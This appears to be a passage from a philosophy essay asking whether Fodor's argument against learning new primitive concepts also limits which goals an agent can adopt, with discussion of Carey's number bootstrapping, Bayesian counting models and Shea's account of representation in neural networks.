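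But the four steps concern only a single moment. Write C(t) for everything an agent can build at time t. A goal chosen at time t belongs to C(t), but C(t) must equal C(0), everything the agent could build at birth, only if we add the premise that learning never adds a primitive. Fodor's 1975 argument about concepts supplies this premise, which leads to the much stronger conclusion that no learner ever extends its goal space by learning. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf denies the premise and proposes ways people could learn new primitives. If he is right, the stronger conclusion fails, but the four steps still hold.

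### Sixty goals

A learner might be able to think of three actions (hand to Ana, hand to Ben, put on the shelf), four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and five kinds of object (block, ball, cup, car, doll). If each goal combines one of each, as in HAND ANA THE RED BLOCK, there are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 goals. Joining any two of these with AND gives another 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770, and joining any three gives 34,220 more. With no limit on the number joined, the total is 2^60 − 1, which is over a billion billion.

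Suppose the learner starts out rating each of the original 60 goals at 0. It happens to hand Ana the red block, she is delighted, and it now rates that goal at 0.9 and the others still at 0. As with the hypotheses about daxes, the learner has only changed the scores of items already on its list.

None of the goals is SHARE THE BLOCKS FAIRLY, even though pursuing some of them would produce fair shares. If the room contains only a red block and a blue block, a learner that hands Ana the red one and Ben the blue one divides them equally. If there are four blocks, the same learner stops after handing out two because it has achieved its goal.

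The learner can get closer if we also give it OR. There are six ways to divide four blocks, one of each colour, equally between two children. The learner can describe each division by joining four of its goals with AND, and then join the six descriptions with OR. In this room, the resulting goal is met exactly when the shares are equal. But it is still only a list of six arrangements. If someone brings in two purple blocks, or a third child sits down, the learner can't work out from the list what to do, whereas a child who wants to share fairly at least knows to look for a fair way to divide the blocks.

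So two goals can match on every outcome in one room and still be different goals. Fodor made a similar point about experiments in which people sort cards. Picking out the red triangles divides the pack the same way as picking out every card that is either not red or not a triangle. Yet people who think of the task the first way typically learn it faster. Fodor concluded that what matters is which choice the person thinks he is making.

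More of the same vocabulary would not help. A fifth colour would raise the number of basic goals from 60 to 75, and none of the new ones would be about sharing. The learner needs something like EACH CHILD and THE SAME NUMBER, and even these would let it represent only equal shares. It would need still more to see that equal shares might be unfair if Ben had brought all the blocks from home.

Letting the learner set its own goals, as the robot arm did with its points in the air, would not help either. Carbonell (1982), in *Where Do Goals Come From*, complained that the planning programs of the time did nothing until someone gave them a goal, and stopped again once they had dealt with it. He listed the sources from which people get goals, including bodily drives, steps towards other goals, social teaching, enjoyment and deliberate reasoning. A camper who works out that the noise outside may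 be a grizzly bear acquires the goal of self-preservation by reasoning, but self-preservation is hardly a new kind of goal. Even with most of these sources, the learner would still have the same 60 basic goals.

### A goal is not true or false

Fodor's learner keeps a hypothesis because the evidence supports it. Nothing quite like this happens when someone adopts a goal. When a learner wants Ana to have the red block, its goal involves the thought "Ana has the red block," which is either true or false. But the learner wants this thought to be true without claiming that it is, so it has made no mistake if the block is still on the floor.

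Fodor's 2008 argument doesn't apply directly to goals, because it depends on the learner having to confirm a hypothesis that contains the new concept, and people can adopt a goal without confirming anything. But the four steps require only that the learner represent the goal, which it has to do whether it is judging, hoping or wanting.

A Fodorian might add that a goal usually has a related hypothesis. "It is worth handing Ana the red block" seems like a claim that experience could support, and nobody can consider it without representing the goal. Fodor argued this way against psychologists who preferred to talk about the strength of habits. Once they attach strengths to the generalisations a learner might draw from its experience, he argued, their theory of how rewards change those strengths is a theory of confirmation under another name.

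This may not hold for goals, since a child can take to a game without drawing any conclusion about its merits. Weiskopf's broader conception of learning allows for this. He counts a psychological process as learning if it responds to the environment and makes a lasting change that helps the creature cope better with some task or do something new. People who learn to answer "XOL" when they see "WEV" have acquired an association and need not have confirmed a proposition. Taking to a game might be similar, in which case adopting a goal can be learning even when there is nothing to confirm.

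This difference between goals and concepts doesn't defeat the argument, but it does show where to look for novelty. The child who takes to the game can think of nothing it couldn't think of before, and yet it cares about something new. (Galen Strawson's dilemma about new values concerns whether it could have had a reason to.)

### Doing what she is doing

Now suppose the learner can also think WHAT SHE IS DOING. It watches Ana deal out the blocks, one to each child in turn, and adopts the goal DO WHAT SHE IS DOING. If it copies her accurately, the children end up with equal shares. The learner has then aimed at and achieved something it could not have described in terms of actions, colours and objects.

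People often set goals like this. An apprentice tries to cut a joint like the one on the bench, and a diner who can't read the menu orders whatever the people at the next table are having. Neither needs a concept of what makes the joint or the dish what it is.

The Fodorian will correctly point out that DO WHAT SHE IS DOING is itself a combination of things the learner could already think. But the goal works like a spreadsheet cell that displays whatever is in another cell. Its formula stays the same, while the value it displays depends on what someone types in the other cell. With this one representation, the learner can aim at equal shares today and at a tower of cups tomorrow, depending on what Ana is doing. So what the learner can aim at no longer depends only on its primitives and rules.

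We therefore have to decide whether a goal is the outcome the agent is aiming at or the agent's representation of that outcome. If it is the outcome, the argument fails, because the learner has chosen something it had no independent way to represent. If it is the representation, the argument stands. The philosopher John Pollock's definition of goals in *Evaluative Cognition* favours the second answer. He defines them as situation-types that the agent values, where a situation-type is a partial description of how the world might be. "The blocks are in equal shares" and "I have done what she is doing" are different partial descriptions, even when both come true together.

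Distinguishing them also matters in practice. Suppose Ana slips herself an extra block. A learner whose goal is to copy her has to do the same to succeed, whereas one that wants equal shares ought to object. When Ana goes home, the copier has nothing left to copy. How the learner represents its goal determines what counts as success and what it should do next, which is much of what we want to know when we ask what someone's goal is. On balance, the Fodorian has the stronger case, but only after giving up any claim about which outcomes a learner can aim at.

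Something similar happens when a learner holds a goal as a picture, as when a child tries to make a tower look like the one on the box. Many cognitive scientists think that minds use images and maps as well as sentences, and Fodor allowed for images. Pictures have parts that combine, so they also have a closure, but it differs from that of sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, joining two pictures with "or" doesn't give another picture. A picture can show one of the six equal divisions of the blocks, but it can't express that any of the six would do.

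Still, after a month of copying Ana as she deals out blocks, the learner has seen and produced dozens of equal shares, and it might come to understand what they have in common. The four steps don't address this possibility. Fodor would say either that the concept of an equal share was already within the learner's closure or that the experience triggered it.

### Goals that change along the way

People often find out what they want by trying to get something else. A woman sets out to build a bookcase in an alcove, discovers that the alcove is too shallow for books, and makes a narrow rack for her postcards instead. She didn't choose the rack from a set of options at the start, so describing her as picking one goal from a fixed space can seem wrong.

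However, a goal can change many times without leaving the closure. If her first goal lies within it, and each revision only adds, removes or rearranges parts that she can already represent, then every later goal lies within it too.

Concepts can change in the same way. At the 2005 Cognitive Science Society symposium, Jean Mandler said she was over fifty when she noticed that people's eyes are level with their ears, not higher as she had always thought. She described the discovery as a new part of her concept FACE, but she presumably already had the concepts of eyes, ears and being level.

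The postcard rack is a newly formed goal, and perhaps a newly reachable one, since the woman might never have thought of it without the failed bookcase. The Fodorian can accept all of this, because the argument is only about whether she had the means to represent the goal, not how she arrived at it.

Pursuing a goal sometimes seems to change both the goal and the concepts available for forming goals. A man takes up wine tasting to impress his colleagues, and a year later he is looking for a particular kind of acidity that he could not previously have thought about. This goes beyond revising a goal with the concepts he already had. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on decision theory, makes a comparable distinction for beliefs. It treats becoming aware of propositions one had never conceived of as specifying a new prior (a new set of starting probabilities), not as updating the old one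 by Bayes' rule. But an agent may be able to express a proposition it has never conceived of, so this kind of growth in awareness need not involve any new primitives.

If the wine taster really has acquired a new primitive, then his goal space has grown. Fodor distinguished concept learning from what he called sensory learning, such as finding out what a steak tastes like or how middle C sounds on an oboe, in which the remembered experience is typically all that one learns. So he could say that the man acquired a taste without learning a concept. This protects his thesis about concept learning, but one could reasonably reply that the man's goals have still outgrown their original range. The four steps still hold, because the wine enlarged the range before the man could choose a goal from the new part of it.

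### Goals that come about by chance

An agent could also produce goals at random. In the simplest case, it rolls a sixty-sided die and pursues whichever goal comes up. The roll determines which goal the agent pursues but doesn't change the set of possible goals. Fodor made the same point about psychologists who describe learners as sampling the properties of what they see. He argued that the sample has to come from properties the learner can represent.

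With a billion billion combinations, the learner has to assemble a goal as it goes along, and it is extremely unlikely to arrive at any particular one. Deigan's point about luck therefore applies here too. The learner may come up with a goal that it was not able to come up with, in the ordinary sense in which a bad golfer is not able to hit a hole-in-one. Deigan notes that "was able to" can also mean "managed to", as in "yesterday John was able to eat five apples in an hour". In that sense, anyone who forms a goal was by definition able to form it, whatever they could do beforehand. So luck is a reason to call the goal new, and perhaps to deny that the learner already had it. But the goal is still inside the closure, because the learner assembled it from its own parts.

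Chance can also affect what an agent does, as opposed to what it aims at. The learner might drop an armful of blocks that happen to fall into two equal heaps. The heaps are an outcome but not yet a goal, because the learner didn't have them in mind. Fodor discusses the Reverend Spooner, who wanted someone to pick his hat up and cried, "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" We say that he was trying to ask about his hat because that is what he had in mind. But the learner might like the look of the two heaps and try to do *that* again. It would then have a goal that it holds by pointing to the result of its own accident.

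Finally, a random change might alter the learner itself. If a fault in its program happened to add working symbols for EACH CHILD and THE SAME NUMBER, the learner could aim at equal shares for the first time. The goal would be newly expressible, which is the most demanding sense of "new" that concerns what an agent can represent. Fodor would answer that the learner had acquired these concepts without learning them, as if from a pill. That answer is consistent, but in giving it Fodor would concede that a goal space can grow. He could insist only that the learner did not bring about the growth by choosing or by reasoning from evidence.

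### Closure and history

The argument still supports a claim about closure, that whenever an agent chooses a goal, the primitives and rules it has at that moment are already enough to build its representation of that goal. The goal may still be one that nobody has thought of before. The agent may have reached it by a fluke or after years of false starts, and may have been unable to represent it a year earlier. The claim holds for both the preschooler who pretended the red spots were lava and whoever invented chess.

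The claim is useful for the sixty-goal learner because we wrote down its primitives and can check what it can't aim at. Nobody has such a list for human beings. Weiskopf says the search for a set of primitives from which people could build all their word-sized concepts has not been encouraging. Until someone finds one, we can't use the argument to identify any particular goal that a person could never choose. Even a complete list would describe only what that person could aim at now, unless Fodor was also right that learning cannot add to the list.

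## Carey's reply: learning new concepts through placeholder words

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that learning can add to the list. She agrees with Fodor that learners can state a hypothesis only in concepts they already have. But she thinks that children and scientists can also make new concepts, which let them state hypotheses they could not have stated before. Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, summarises her 2009 book in three theses:

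1. Infants start with some innate concepts, not only with sensations and perceptions.
2. Children later acquire systems of concepts that can express things their earlier systems could not.
3. One way they do this is "Quinian bootstrapping", named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first picks up a set of linked symbols that mean little or nothing to her, and gives them meaning afterwards.

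Carey calls the symbols placeholders. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, she explains that she calls the learning process "bootstrapping" partly because pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps is impossible, and many people have argued that this kind of learning is too.

### What infants start with

Carey uses "innate" to mean "not learned". An innate concept might still need some experience to develop, just as children need food to grow taller but don't learn to grow. She thinks infants have concepts of objects, causes, and agents with goals. If so, babies can think of someone as trying to get something before they can talk.

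Infants also have two ways of dealing with quantity. One system keeps a separate mental record of each object, up to three or four. In an experiment that Clarke describes in *Number Nativism* (2025), ten-month-olds could tell two items from three but did no better than chance with three and six. On Carey's view, this system has no symbol for how many objects there are.

The other system estimates larger quantities. How well it tells two quantities apart depends on their ratio, so 9 is easier to tell from 10 than 10 is from 11. It cannot represent exactly one, or the result of adding exactly one.

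A third resource is language, which has words and endings that distinguish one thing from several. Some languages also have special forms for two or three. None of these resources by itself can represent exactly seven.

### How children learn what "seven" means

Many American children can recite the first few number words shortly after their second birthday. In the Give-N task, psychologists test whether children understand these words by asking them for a certain number of objects. A child who knows only "one" hands over one object when asked for one, and several when asked for any other number. A "two-knower" gets one and two right but grabs a handful when asked for three or more, even if she can count aloud to six.

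Carey reports that children learn what "two" means seven to nine months after they learn "one". They then learn "three" and sometimes "four", one at a time. At about three and a half, they seem to work out all at once what the other number words they can recite mean. A child who is a "two-knower" on one test, understanding only "one" and "two", is also a two-knower on the others.

In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey concludes that children already have the concept CAUSE but have to construct number concepts. Her evidence is that they learn words for causing things much faster than number words. They use "break" and "make" correctly almost from the start, and even extend the pattern by saying "eat the baby" when they mean "feed the baby". But they use "two" for months as if it meant "more than one". This difference is evidence against the view that these children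 already have the concept SEVEN and are just slow to find out which word goes with it.

Slow learning doesn't prove this, since a word can be hard to learn even if the learner already has the concept. Georges Rey objects that a child may have a concept long before she shows it. Carey (2014) replies that many people never acquire some concepts despite years of teaching. According to Carey, half of the American students who take the SAT, a college entrance exam, don't understand fractions and decimals.

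Her account of how a child learns the number words goes like this:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five…", which at first means no more to her than "a, b, c, d, e…".
2. She links "one" to a stored model of a single thing, and applies the word to anything she can pair off with that model. She does the same for "two", "three" and perhaps "four", using models with more members.
3. She notices that these are also the first words in her list, and that each step along the list goes with one more thing in the set.
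4. She infers that this holds for the rest of the list, so that "five" means one more than "four", "six" one more than "five", and so on.

Comparing languages provides some evidence for the second step. Slovenian has a special grammatical form for two things, and children who speak it learn "two" earlier than English speakers. Chinese doesn't mark the difference between singular and plural, and Chinese children are slower to learn "one".

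The last step is smaller than it used to seem. *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, a recent draft by Das, Cheyette and colleagues, discusses evidence that many children who pass the Give-N task still can't say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine. Carey herself doubts that a three-year-old has a general concept of the next number. She also accepts newer evidence that some children know that later number words stand for larger numbers before they understand how counting works.

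Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge Language and Number*, warns against using children's grasp of number words as the test of whether they have number concepts. Children obviously learn number words, so this test would make number concepts learned by definition.

### Does the child gain expressive power?

Carey argues that the count list can express more than the small-set system, the approximate system or the grammar of singular and plural. But Fodor's argument is about everything a child could build by combining all three with whatever logic she has. Carey says her account relies on some of the child's logical abilities, and that she has said almost nothing about what they are. If they are powerful enough, the child could have expressed "one more than four" all along.

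Carey answers that some of the information was already in the child's mind, but not in a form the child could think with. The small-set system starts a new record when another object appears, but it has no symbol for "one more". Bootstrapping produces symbols for what was previously only a feature of how the system worked. The dispute about Papert's perceptron is similar. Fodor thought the machine had the concept CONNECTED all along. Carey needs to say that it didn't, which seems the more natural view.

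In a commentary published with the *Précis*, the psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos object that Carey's account undermines itself. She says bootstrapping starts from concepts the child understands and turns them into new ones by a computable process. They argue that we should then be able to use the same computation to translate the new concepts into the old. Carey could avoid this by saying the new concepts simply mature, but then she would no longer be explaining how children learn them.

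Carey replies that bootstrapping constructs a language rather than translating one. We can translate "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy" because English already has the words. A bootstrapping child has no equivalent words, so she uses her old system to build a new one.

This distinction is fair, because a procedure can produce something meaningful without defining what it means, if the meaning depends partly on a connection to the world. Instructions for making a thermometer might mention glass, mercury and a sealed tube but never temperature. Anyone who follows them still ends up with a device whose readings are about temperature, because of how mercury behaves.

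But the distinction helps Carey less with numbers, because she thinks the meaning of a mathematical symbol depends mainly on its role in reasoning. If "seven" gets its meaning from the counting procedure, and the child can already represent every step of that procedure, then it seems the child could already have expressed what "seven" means.

### Is the inference circular?

To infer that each word means one more than the last, the child apparently has to be able to think ONE MORE THAN. Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield made this objection. They imagined a child who concludes that the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. Everything she has learned about "one", "two" and "three" fits this conclusion as well as it fits the correct one. They argued that real children avoid this mistake only because they already have something equivalent to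 the natural numbers.

The philosopher Jacob Beck defended Carey against the charge of circularity in 2017, as De Benedetto and Poth explain in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization* (2024). Beck argues that "computational constraints" guide the child's interpretation of the placeholders. Some constraints are innate tendencies in her reasoning, and others are rules she picks up from outside, as a physics student picks up "force equals mass times acceleration" before understanding it. A constraint can affect how she uses a symbol even if she has no concept of what the symbol will come to mean. De Benedetto and Poth agree that such constraints matter, but object that Beck doesn't say exactly what they are or how they give a symbol its new meaning.

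The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a more specific answer in another commentary on the *Précis*. Before a child understands "one", she hears the word around single things, and single things also cause her mind to open one record. Because the word and the record tend to occur together, she comes to associate them. The combination represents oneness, though neither part did so before. Later she associates saying the next word with adding an object. She doesn't test a hypothesis about number at either point, so she doesn't need number concepts to state such a hypothesis.

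Carey largely agrees, but adds that the child then checks her guess about the number words against further evidence. If so, the child must be able to represent the guess by then. Shea's proposal is still useful because it explains how the child could form the guess without already having the concept. The harder question is whether an association made from three or four examples is enough to give "seven" an exact meaning.

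### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, present a computer model that answers the worry about numbers starting again. The program receives examples of number words paired with sets of objects, and has to find a rule that gives the right word for each set. It starts with:

- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members;
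- operations on sets, such as picking out one member and removing it;
- AND, OR, NOT and IF;
- the ability to move forwards or backwards along the count list and to tell whether two words are the same;
- recursion, which lets a rule use itself.

The program has no built-in operation that takes a number to the next number. But it can build this rule: if the set has one member, say "one"; otherwise, remove a member, apply the same rule to what is left, and say the next word. Given three ducks, the rule removes ducks one at a time until one is left. It gives "one" for that duck, "two" for the pair and "three" for the original set.

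The program uses Bayes' rule to balance how simple a rule is against how well it fits the examples. With ten number words and typical settings, an example has a probability of 0.775 if the rule gives the word the speaker used, 0.1 if it gives no answer, and 0.025 if it gives a different word. A rule therefore does better if it gives no answer for "four" than if it gives a wrong one. This helps explain why the program, like a child, goes through stages in which it knows only "one", then "two", then "three".

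It doesn't start with the counting rule because recursion carries a penalty of about one in 72 billion at these settings. Each correctly labelled set of four or more favours the counting rule over a three-knower's rule by 0.775 to 0.1, or 7.75 to 1. If we ignore other differences between the two rules, 13 such examples outweigh the penalty. Adults use the larger number words much less often when talking to small children, so these examples take time to accumulate.

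The program can also build a rule in which the numbers start again, but this rule is more complicated, so the program chooses ordinary counting unless the examples support the other rule. This is a good answer to Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, because a preference for simpler rules lets the program choose ordinary counting without the prior knowledge of the natural numbers that they thought was required.

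Carey nevertheless denies that the program is bootstrapping in her sense. According to De Benedetto and Poth, she objects that it only tests hypotheses that its starting operations could already express. She is right, but this is a problem for her, because if children have these operations by the age of two, they can learn to count without gaining any expressive power. The counting rule would be newly formed, and perhaps newly reachable, but not newly expressible. Fodor could have accepted this in 1975, but in 1981 he could not easily have accepted that SEVEN has parts.

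Das and colleagues try to do better with a program that can invent a new type of symbol. A three-knower has learned that going from "one" to "two" adds an object, and so does going from "two" to "three". The program detects that these two steps match two steps along the count list. It can then save memory by storing each word as "one more than the word before". From then on, it can add and compare numbers using the words themselves, without representing sets of objects.

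This explains why two-knowers, who have seen only one such step, don't yet make the leap. It also explains why practice in counting small sets helps children make the leap sooner, even if they already know the small number words. In the older model, more examples of words the child already knows make no difference.

Das and colleagues say their approach avoids building in the concepts the child is supposed to learn. But their current program searches among 75 possible systems, including the adult-like number system. Das and colleagues propose that people have a general ability to invent types, which is hard to use until something like the count list suggests how. Fodor could reply that this ability only helps the child reach number concepts she had the means to express from the start.

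Other researchers use "bootstrapping" for something weaker. The model in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) stores the concepts it builds so it can use them as parts of later ones. It predicts that people who see the same evidence in different orders will end up with different concepts. This illustrates how learning can change which concepts someone can reach without changing which ones they can express.

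### Could children combine what they already have?

Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children get their number concepts from the order of the count list. People can recite a list without being able to use its order. Most Americans can sing their national anthem, but they have to run through the words to say whether "stripes" or "gleaming" comes first. Similarly, many children who have just learned to count work out 4 + 3 by counting from "one" instead of "four".

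Spelke thinks the approximate system plays a larger part than Carey allows. When experimenters taught "four" to children who knew the words up to "three", the children misapplied it more often to five things than to much larger sets. She suggests that a word such as "three" lets a child combine information about a set's approximate size with information about the distinct individuals in it. Children might then discover that adding individuals makes a set larger, without an analogy to the list. On this view, language helps children combine concepts they already have, much as Fodor proposed.

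Carey answers that the approximate system cannot supply the idea of exactly one more, and that evidence about older children says little about how two-year-olds learn. She also asks why, if combining the innate systems is enough, people without a count list or a tally system don't construct exact numbers. Her examples include the Pirahã and the Munduruku, two Amazonian peoples with few number words. As for the anthem, a child who can recite a list can at least get from each word to the next, and the counting rule in Piantadosi and colleagues' model requires little more.

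Clarke disputes the evidence about people without number words. Children who spoke only Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, two Australian languages with few number words, did as well as English-speaking children on tasks with up to nine items. In one task, they matched a number of counters to a number of tones, which they could have done by pairing them off one by one. But they also remembered quantities and solved simple addition problems, which is harder to explain in this way.

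Clarke concludes that the ability to represent exact numbers may be innate. Children need not be born with a separate symbol for 62, since they might build it from ONE, TWO, THREE and a way of adding. His evidence comes from the Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children decide whether a grammatical rule applies to new words. If the rule could apply to N words they know, they accept it only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions. For nine words the limit is about 4.1, so they would accept a rule with four exceptions but not five. Clarke argues that children could hardly follow this principle without representing exact numbers. He may be right, but a process in the brain could be sensitive to the difference between four and five without giving the child a concept of either.

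### Weight and density

Carey's case for new expressive power is probably stronger when a child's old concepts are confused. Many children say a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Carey thinks they have a single concept, roughly "heaviness", where adults have separate concepts of weight and density. They can't get the adult concepts by adding parts to this one, because the child's concept doesn't make sense from the adult point of view.

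A teacher might give these children the formula "density equals weight divided by volume". At first they can understand only that one thing equals a second thing divided by a third. A curriculum by Carol Smith gives the words meaning in several ways. Pupils who say that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain how fifty grains can weigh something. The class also studies boxes of dots, in which the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density.

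Carey herself says that DENSITY is a complex concept for anyone who has WEIGHT, VOLUME and division. The new primitive, if there is one, is WEIGHT, understood as something that every piece of matter has, however light it feels. A Fodorian who says that children had this concept all along but were slow to use it has to explain why they consistently answer as if they lacked it, whether sorting objects, measuring them or predicting what will float.

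Scientists use placeholders too. Kepler supposed that something in the sun moved the planets and called it *vis motrix*, "moving force", before anyone had a theory of gravity. Margolis and Laurence (*Beyond the building blocks model*, 2011) point out that Kepler understood this hypothesis, unlike a child who recites number words without understanding them. They conclude that bootstrapping is not a single process. Kepler's placeholder was a description, "whatever in the sun moves the planets", that he could build from concepts he already had.

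### Pursuing a goal before understanding it

People often take up a goal as a placeholder, though Carey doesn't apply bootstrapping to goals. A girl learning chess hears that she should try to get checkmate. She may know only that checkmate wins the game, that it involves the king, and that players say "check" when they are getting close. She can already try for it, though she might have to ask whether she has succeeded.

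This goal doesn't require new expressive power. Someone can tell her in a minute that checkmate means attacking the king so that the opponent has no legal way to save it. She already has all the concepts in this definition, so the goal is newly formed. Unusually, she adopted it before she could say what it was.

"Write a proof" takes longer to understand. A student asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even might write "3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, therefore it is always true". His teacher rejects this and shows him how to write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers, so that their sum is 2(a + b + 1). At first he tries to produce whatever the teacher will accept. After a year of failed attempts and corrections, he understands that a proof has to rule out every exception, and he can find a gap in an argument that his teacher has approved.

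Over the year, his standard of success has changed from the teacher's approval to something he can judge for himself. If a goal is the agent's representation of what it is aiming at, he now has a new goal, though he still calls it by the same name.

Carey's theory of meaning gives us a reason to say it is also partly the same goal. She thinks a concept's content depends on what it refers to and on part of its role in thought. She also thinks we can borrow a word's reference from the people we learn it from. So the student's word "proof" may have referred to proofs from the start, although he didn't yet know what made something a proof. This explains why the teacher's corrections help him do what he was already trying to do.

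It won't always be clear whether a learner has changed his goal or just learned more about it. Rips and Hespos raise the same problem for concepts. Finding out that daisies cause hay fever, for example, doesn't change what "daisy" means. If the student learns a new technique for writing proofs, he presumably still has the same goal. Learning that examples are not enough is more like a change in the goal.

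The student's goal was newly formed. It was also newly reachable, because he needed the practice to understand it. It was probably not newly expressible, since he could already think about every case and about one thing following from another.

Finding the densest block is a better candidate for a genuinely new goal. A pupil who has only the concept of heaviness will pick the heaviest block, and she can't yet represent what her teacher wants her to find. After working through Smith's curriculum, she can. If Carey is right about weight and density, the pupil has acquired, through learning, a goal that no combination of her earlier concepts could express.

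This would not refute the argument that an agent can choose only a goal it can represent at the time. When the pupil first chose to look for "the densest block", she chose a placeholder goal, which she could represent. But her attempts to achieve it helped her acquire the concepts for the goal her teacher had in mind. Fodor can't explain this as easily as he can explain the wine taster's new goals, because the pupil's choice of a goal and her reasoning about the evidence helped to enlarge the range of goals she could represent.

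Acquiring a new goal may not always take so much work. Margolis and Laurence suggest that someone can acquire the concept of an unfamiliar ritual by making a new mental symbol for it and attaching information to the symbol over time. No single piece of information defines the ritual, and any of it could turn out to be wrong, so the concept can be primitive. A newcomer could then aim to perform the ritual properly while still finding out what it involves. The Fodorian will probably reply that the symbol just abbreviates a description such as "the thing these people do at sunrise". That would be hard to maintain if the newcomer could discover that sunrise was the wrong time for the ritual.

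A learner can come to understand a goal without caring about it. The student may go on writing proofs only for the grade, or he may start to want a good proof for its own sake. It is a separate question whether he could already have had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a "proleptic" reason to want this.

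## The reply from representation learning

Carey's bootstrapping child starts with symbols, even if they mean very little to her at first. Another reply to Fodor comes from representation learning, in which a system forms its own internal features from data that need not mean anything. If a learner can form a new primitive concept from such data, it never has to state a hypothesis that contains that concept.

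Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, traces Fodor's argument to the assumption that a psychological process can lead from old representations to a new one only if the step makes sense given what the old ones mean, as a conclusion makes sense given its premises. Fodor treated every other way of getting a concept as non-psychological, like a blow to the head. Shea thinks artificial neural networks are a counterexample.

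### From information to representation

Shea distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. One thing carries information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other. A wet pavement carries information about rain, but it isn't right or wrong about whether it has rained. A person who sees it and thinks that it has rained is wrong if somebody has just hosed it down. Shea claims that learning can turn mere information into representations, which can be right or wrong.

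A neural network consists of simple units that add up the signals they receive and pass on signals of their own. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. There is usually at least one hidden layer of units between the input and the output.

Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that turned written English into phonemes, the sounds of speech. Its weights were arbitrary at the start, and the patterns of activity in its hidden layer did not form relevant groups. The trainers corrected only its output. After training, the hidden patterns fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used this distinction to produce the right sound.

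NETtalk represented letters from the start, but Shea denies that it built VOWEL out of them, because the network never defined a vowel as some complicated property of strings of letters. The letters were only part of what caused the two groups to form.

Other networks start with even less. One colour classifier received measurements of the light that each sample reflected at 12 wavelengths. Each measurement was an eight-digit binary number, so the network had 96 input units, and no single digit represented anything by itself.

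When people said that networks have "distributed" representations, Fodor asked what the representations were distributed over. If the answer was neurons, this was only a claim about how brains store representations. If the answer was other representations, it was the old project of building complex concepts from simple ones, which he thought had failed. Shea answers that they can be distributed over units that carry information but represent nothing. These units explain how the new representation develops, without being parts of its meaning.

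Whether NETtalk represents vowels depends on what gives a representation its meaning, which philosophers disagree about. Shea applies two theories, one of them Fodor's own. Both imply that the hidden layer represents vowels only after training.

Still, someone with the concept VOWEL can wonder whether Welsh has more vowels than English, and NETtalk cannot. Shea says he discusses concepts and simpler representations interchangeably because Fodor's argument applies to both. So NETtalk is good evidence that a system can learn a new representation without building it from old ones, but weaker evidence that concepts can be learned this way.

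### What keeps a concept attached to its object

Laurence and Margolis deal with concepts directly, and they too use Fodor's theory of meaning against him. According to that theory, a mental symbol means *zebra* if zebras reliably activate it and anything else that activates it does so only because zebras do. A horse in bad light might activate ZEBRA, but it wouldn't if zebras didn't. The theory doesn't require the thinker to have any particular belief about zebras.

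Something in the thinker's mind must nevertheless keep the symbol connected to zebras. Laurence and Margolis call this a sustaining mechanism. For a kind of animal, they suggest, it could develop like this:

1. A child sees an unfamiliar animal and opens a new mental symbol for it.
2. She stores its shape, markings, movements and sounds with the symbol.
3. She also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so she will withdraw the symbol from a convincing toy when she finds out what is inside.

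The stored information determines when the child applies the symbol, but it doesn't define the symbol. She could discover that some zebras have no stripes and keep the same concept. ZEBRA is therefore primitive, although she needed other representations to acquire it.

Experiments suggest that young children have the tendencies this account requires. In one study that Laurence and Margolis describe, three-year-olds who had learned a new noun for an object applied it to 95% of objects with the same shape and 60% of objects with a different shape. In another, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to say that a dog had changed its identity or function if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur. They thought neither kind of change mattered much for a jar. These results show that children have the tendencies early enough, but not that the tendencies produce new concepts.

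Fodor's main objection was that learning a theory about something may give you the concept of it even though you didn't learn the concept itself. The ancient Greeks who thought that stars were holes in the heavens could still think about stars, but it seems odd to say that they learned STAR by learning something so wrong. Someone might even get a theory of the planets, and with it the concept PLANET, from being dropped on the head. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor has to show that nobody ever learns a concept by learning a theory, and a few freak cases don't establish that, just as penguins don't establish that birds can't fly. The child with the zebra, by contrast, gets her information from zebras, through abilities whose function is to collect it.

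This dispute matters less for goals than for concepts. Whether the child has learned ZEBRA or merely acquired it, she can now set out to find a zebra, which she couldn't do before.

### Making a new symbol

Laurence and Margolis say little about how the child introduces a new symbol. Weiskopf calls this step "coining". The learner judges that there is some kind of thing worth keeping track of, then assigns an unused mental symbol to it. For example, a child who sees her father shave can think of THE KIND OF THING DADDY USES ON HIS FACE EVERY MORNING and coin RAZOR for whatever that is.

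If RAZOR just abbreviated the description, she would have gained a shorter symbol but no expressive power. Weiskopf says the description only settles what the symbol refers to. If her father grows a beard, there is no longer a kind of thing he uses on his face every morning, so a goal framed in those words would give her nothing to look for. She could still look for a razor if she framed the goal with RAZOR instead.

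A Fodorian can object that the thinker could pick out razors all along, though indirectly. Weiskopf answers that picking out the right things isn't enough to have the concept. Someone who could point to every cat in the world and think "that one, or that one..." would pick out all the cats without having the concept CAT. He therefore measures expressive power by the properties a thinker can represent directly, and by this measure coining a concept increases it.

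This answer depends partly on what other concepts the child has. If she could already think THE KIND OF THING DADDY *ACTUALLY* USES, with "actually" tying the description to how things are now, that thought would still pick out razors after he grew the beard, and RAZOR would add much less. Weiskopf suspects that acquiring a concept like ACTUAL takes more sophistication than coining, which seems right for a small child but is less clear for an adult.

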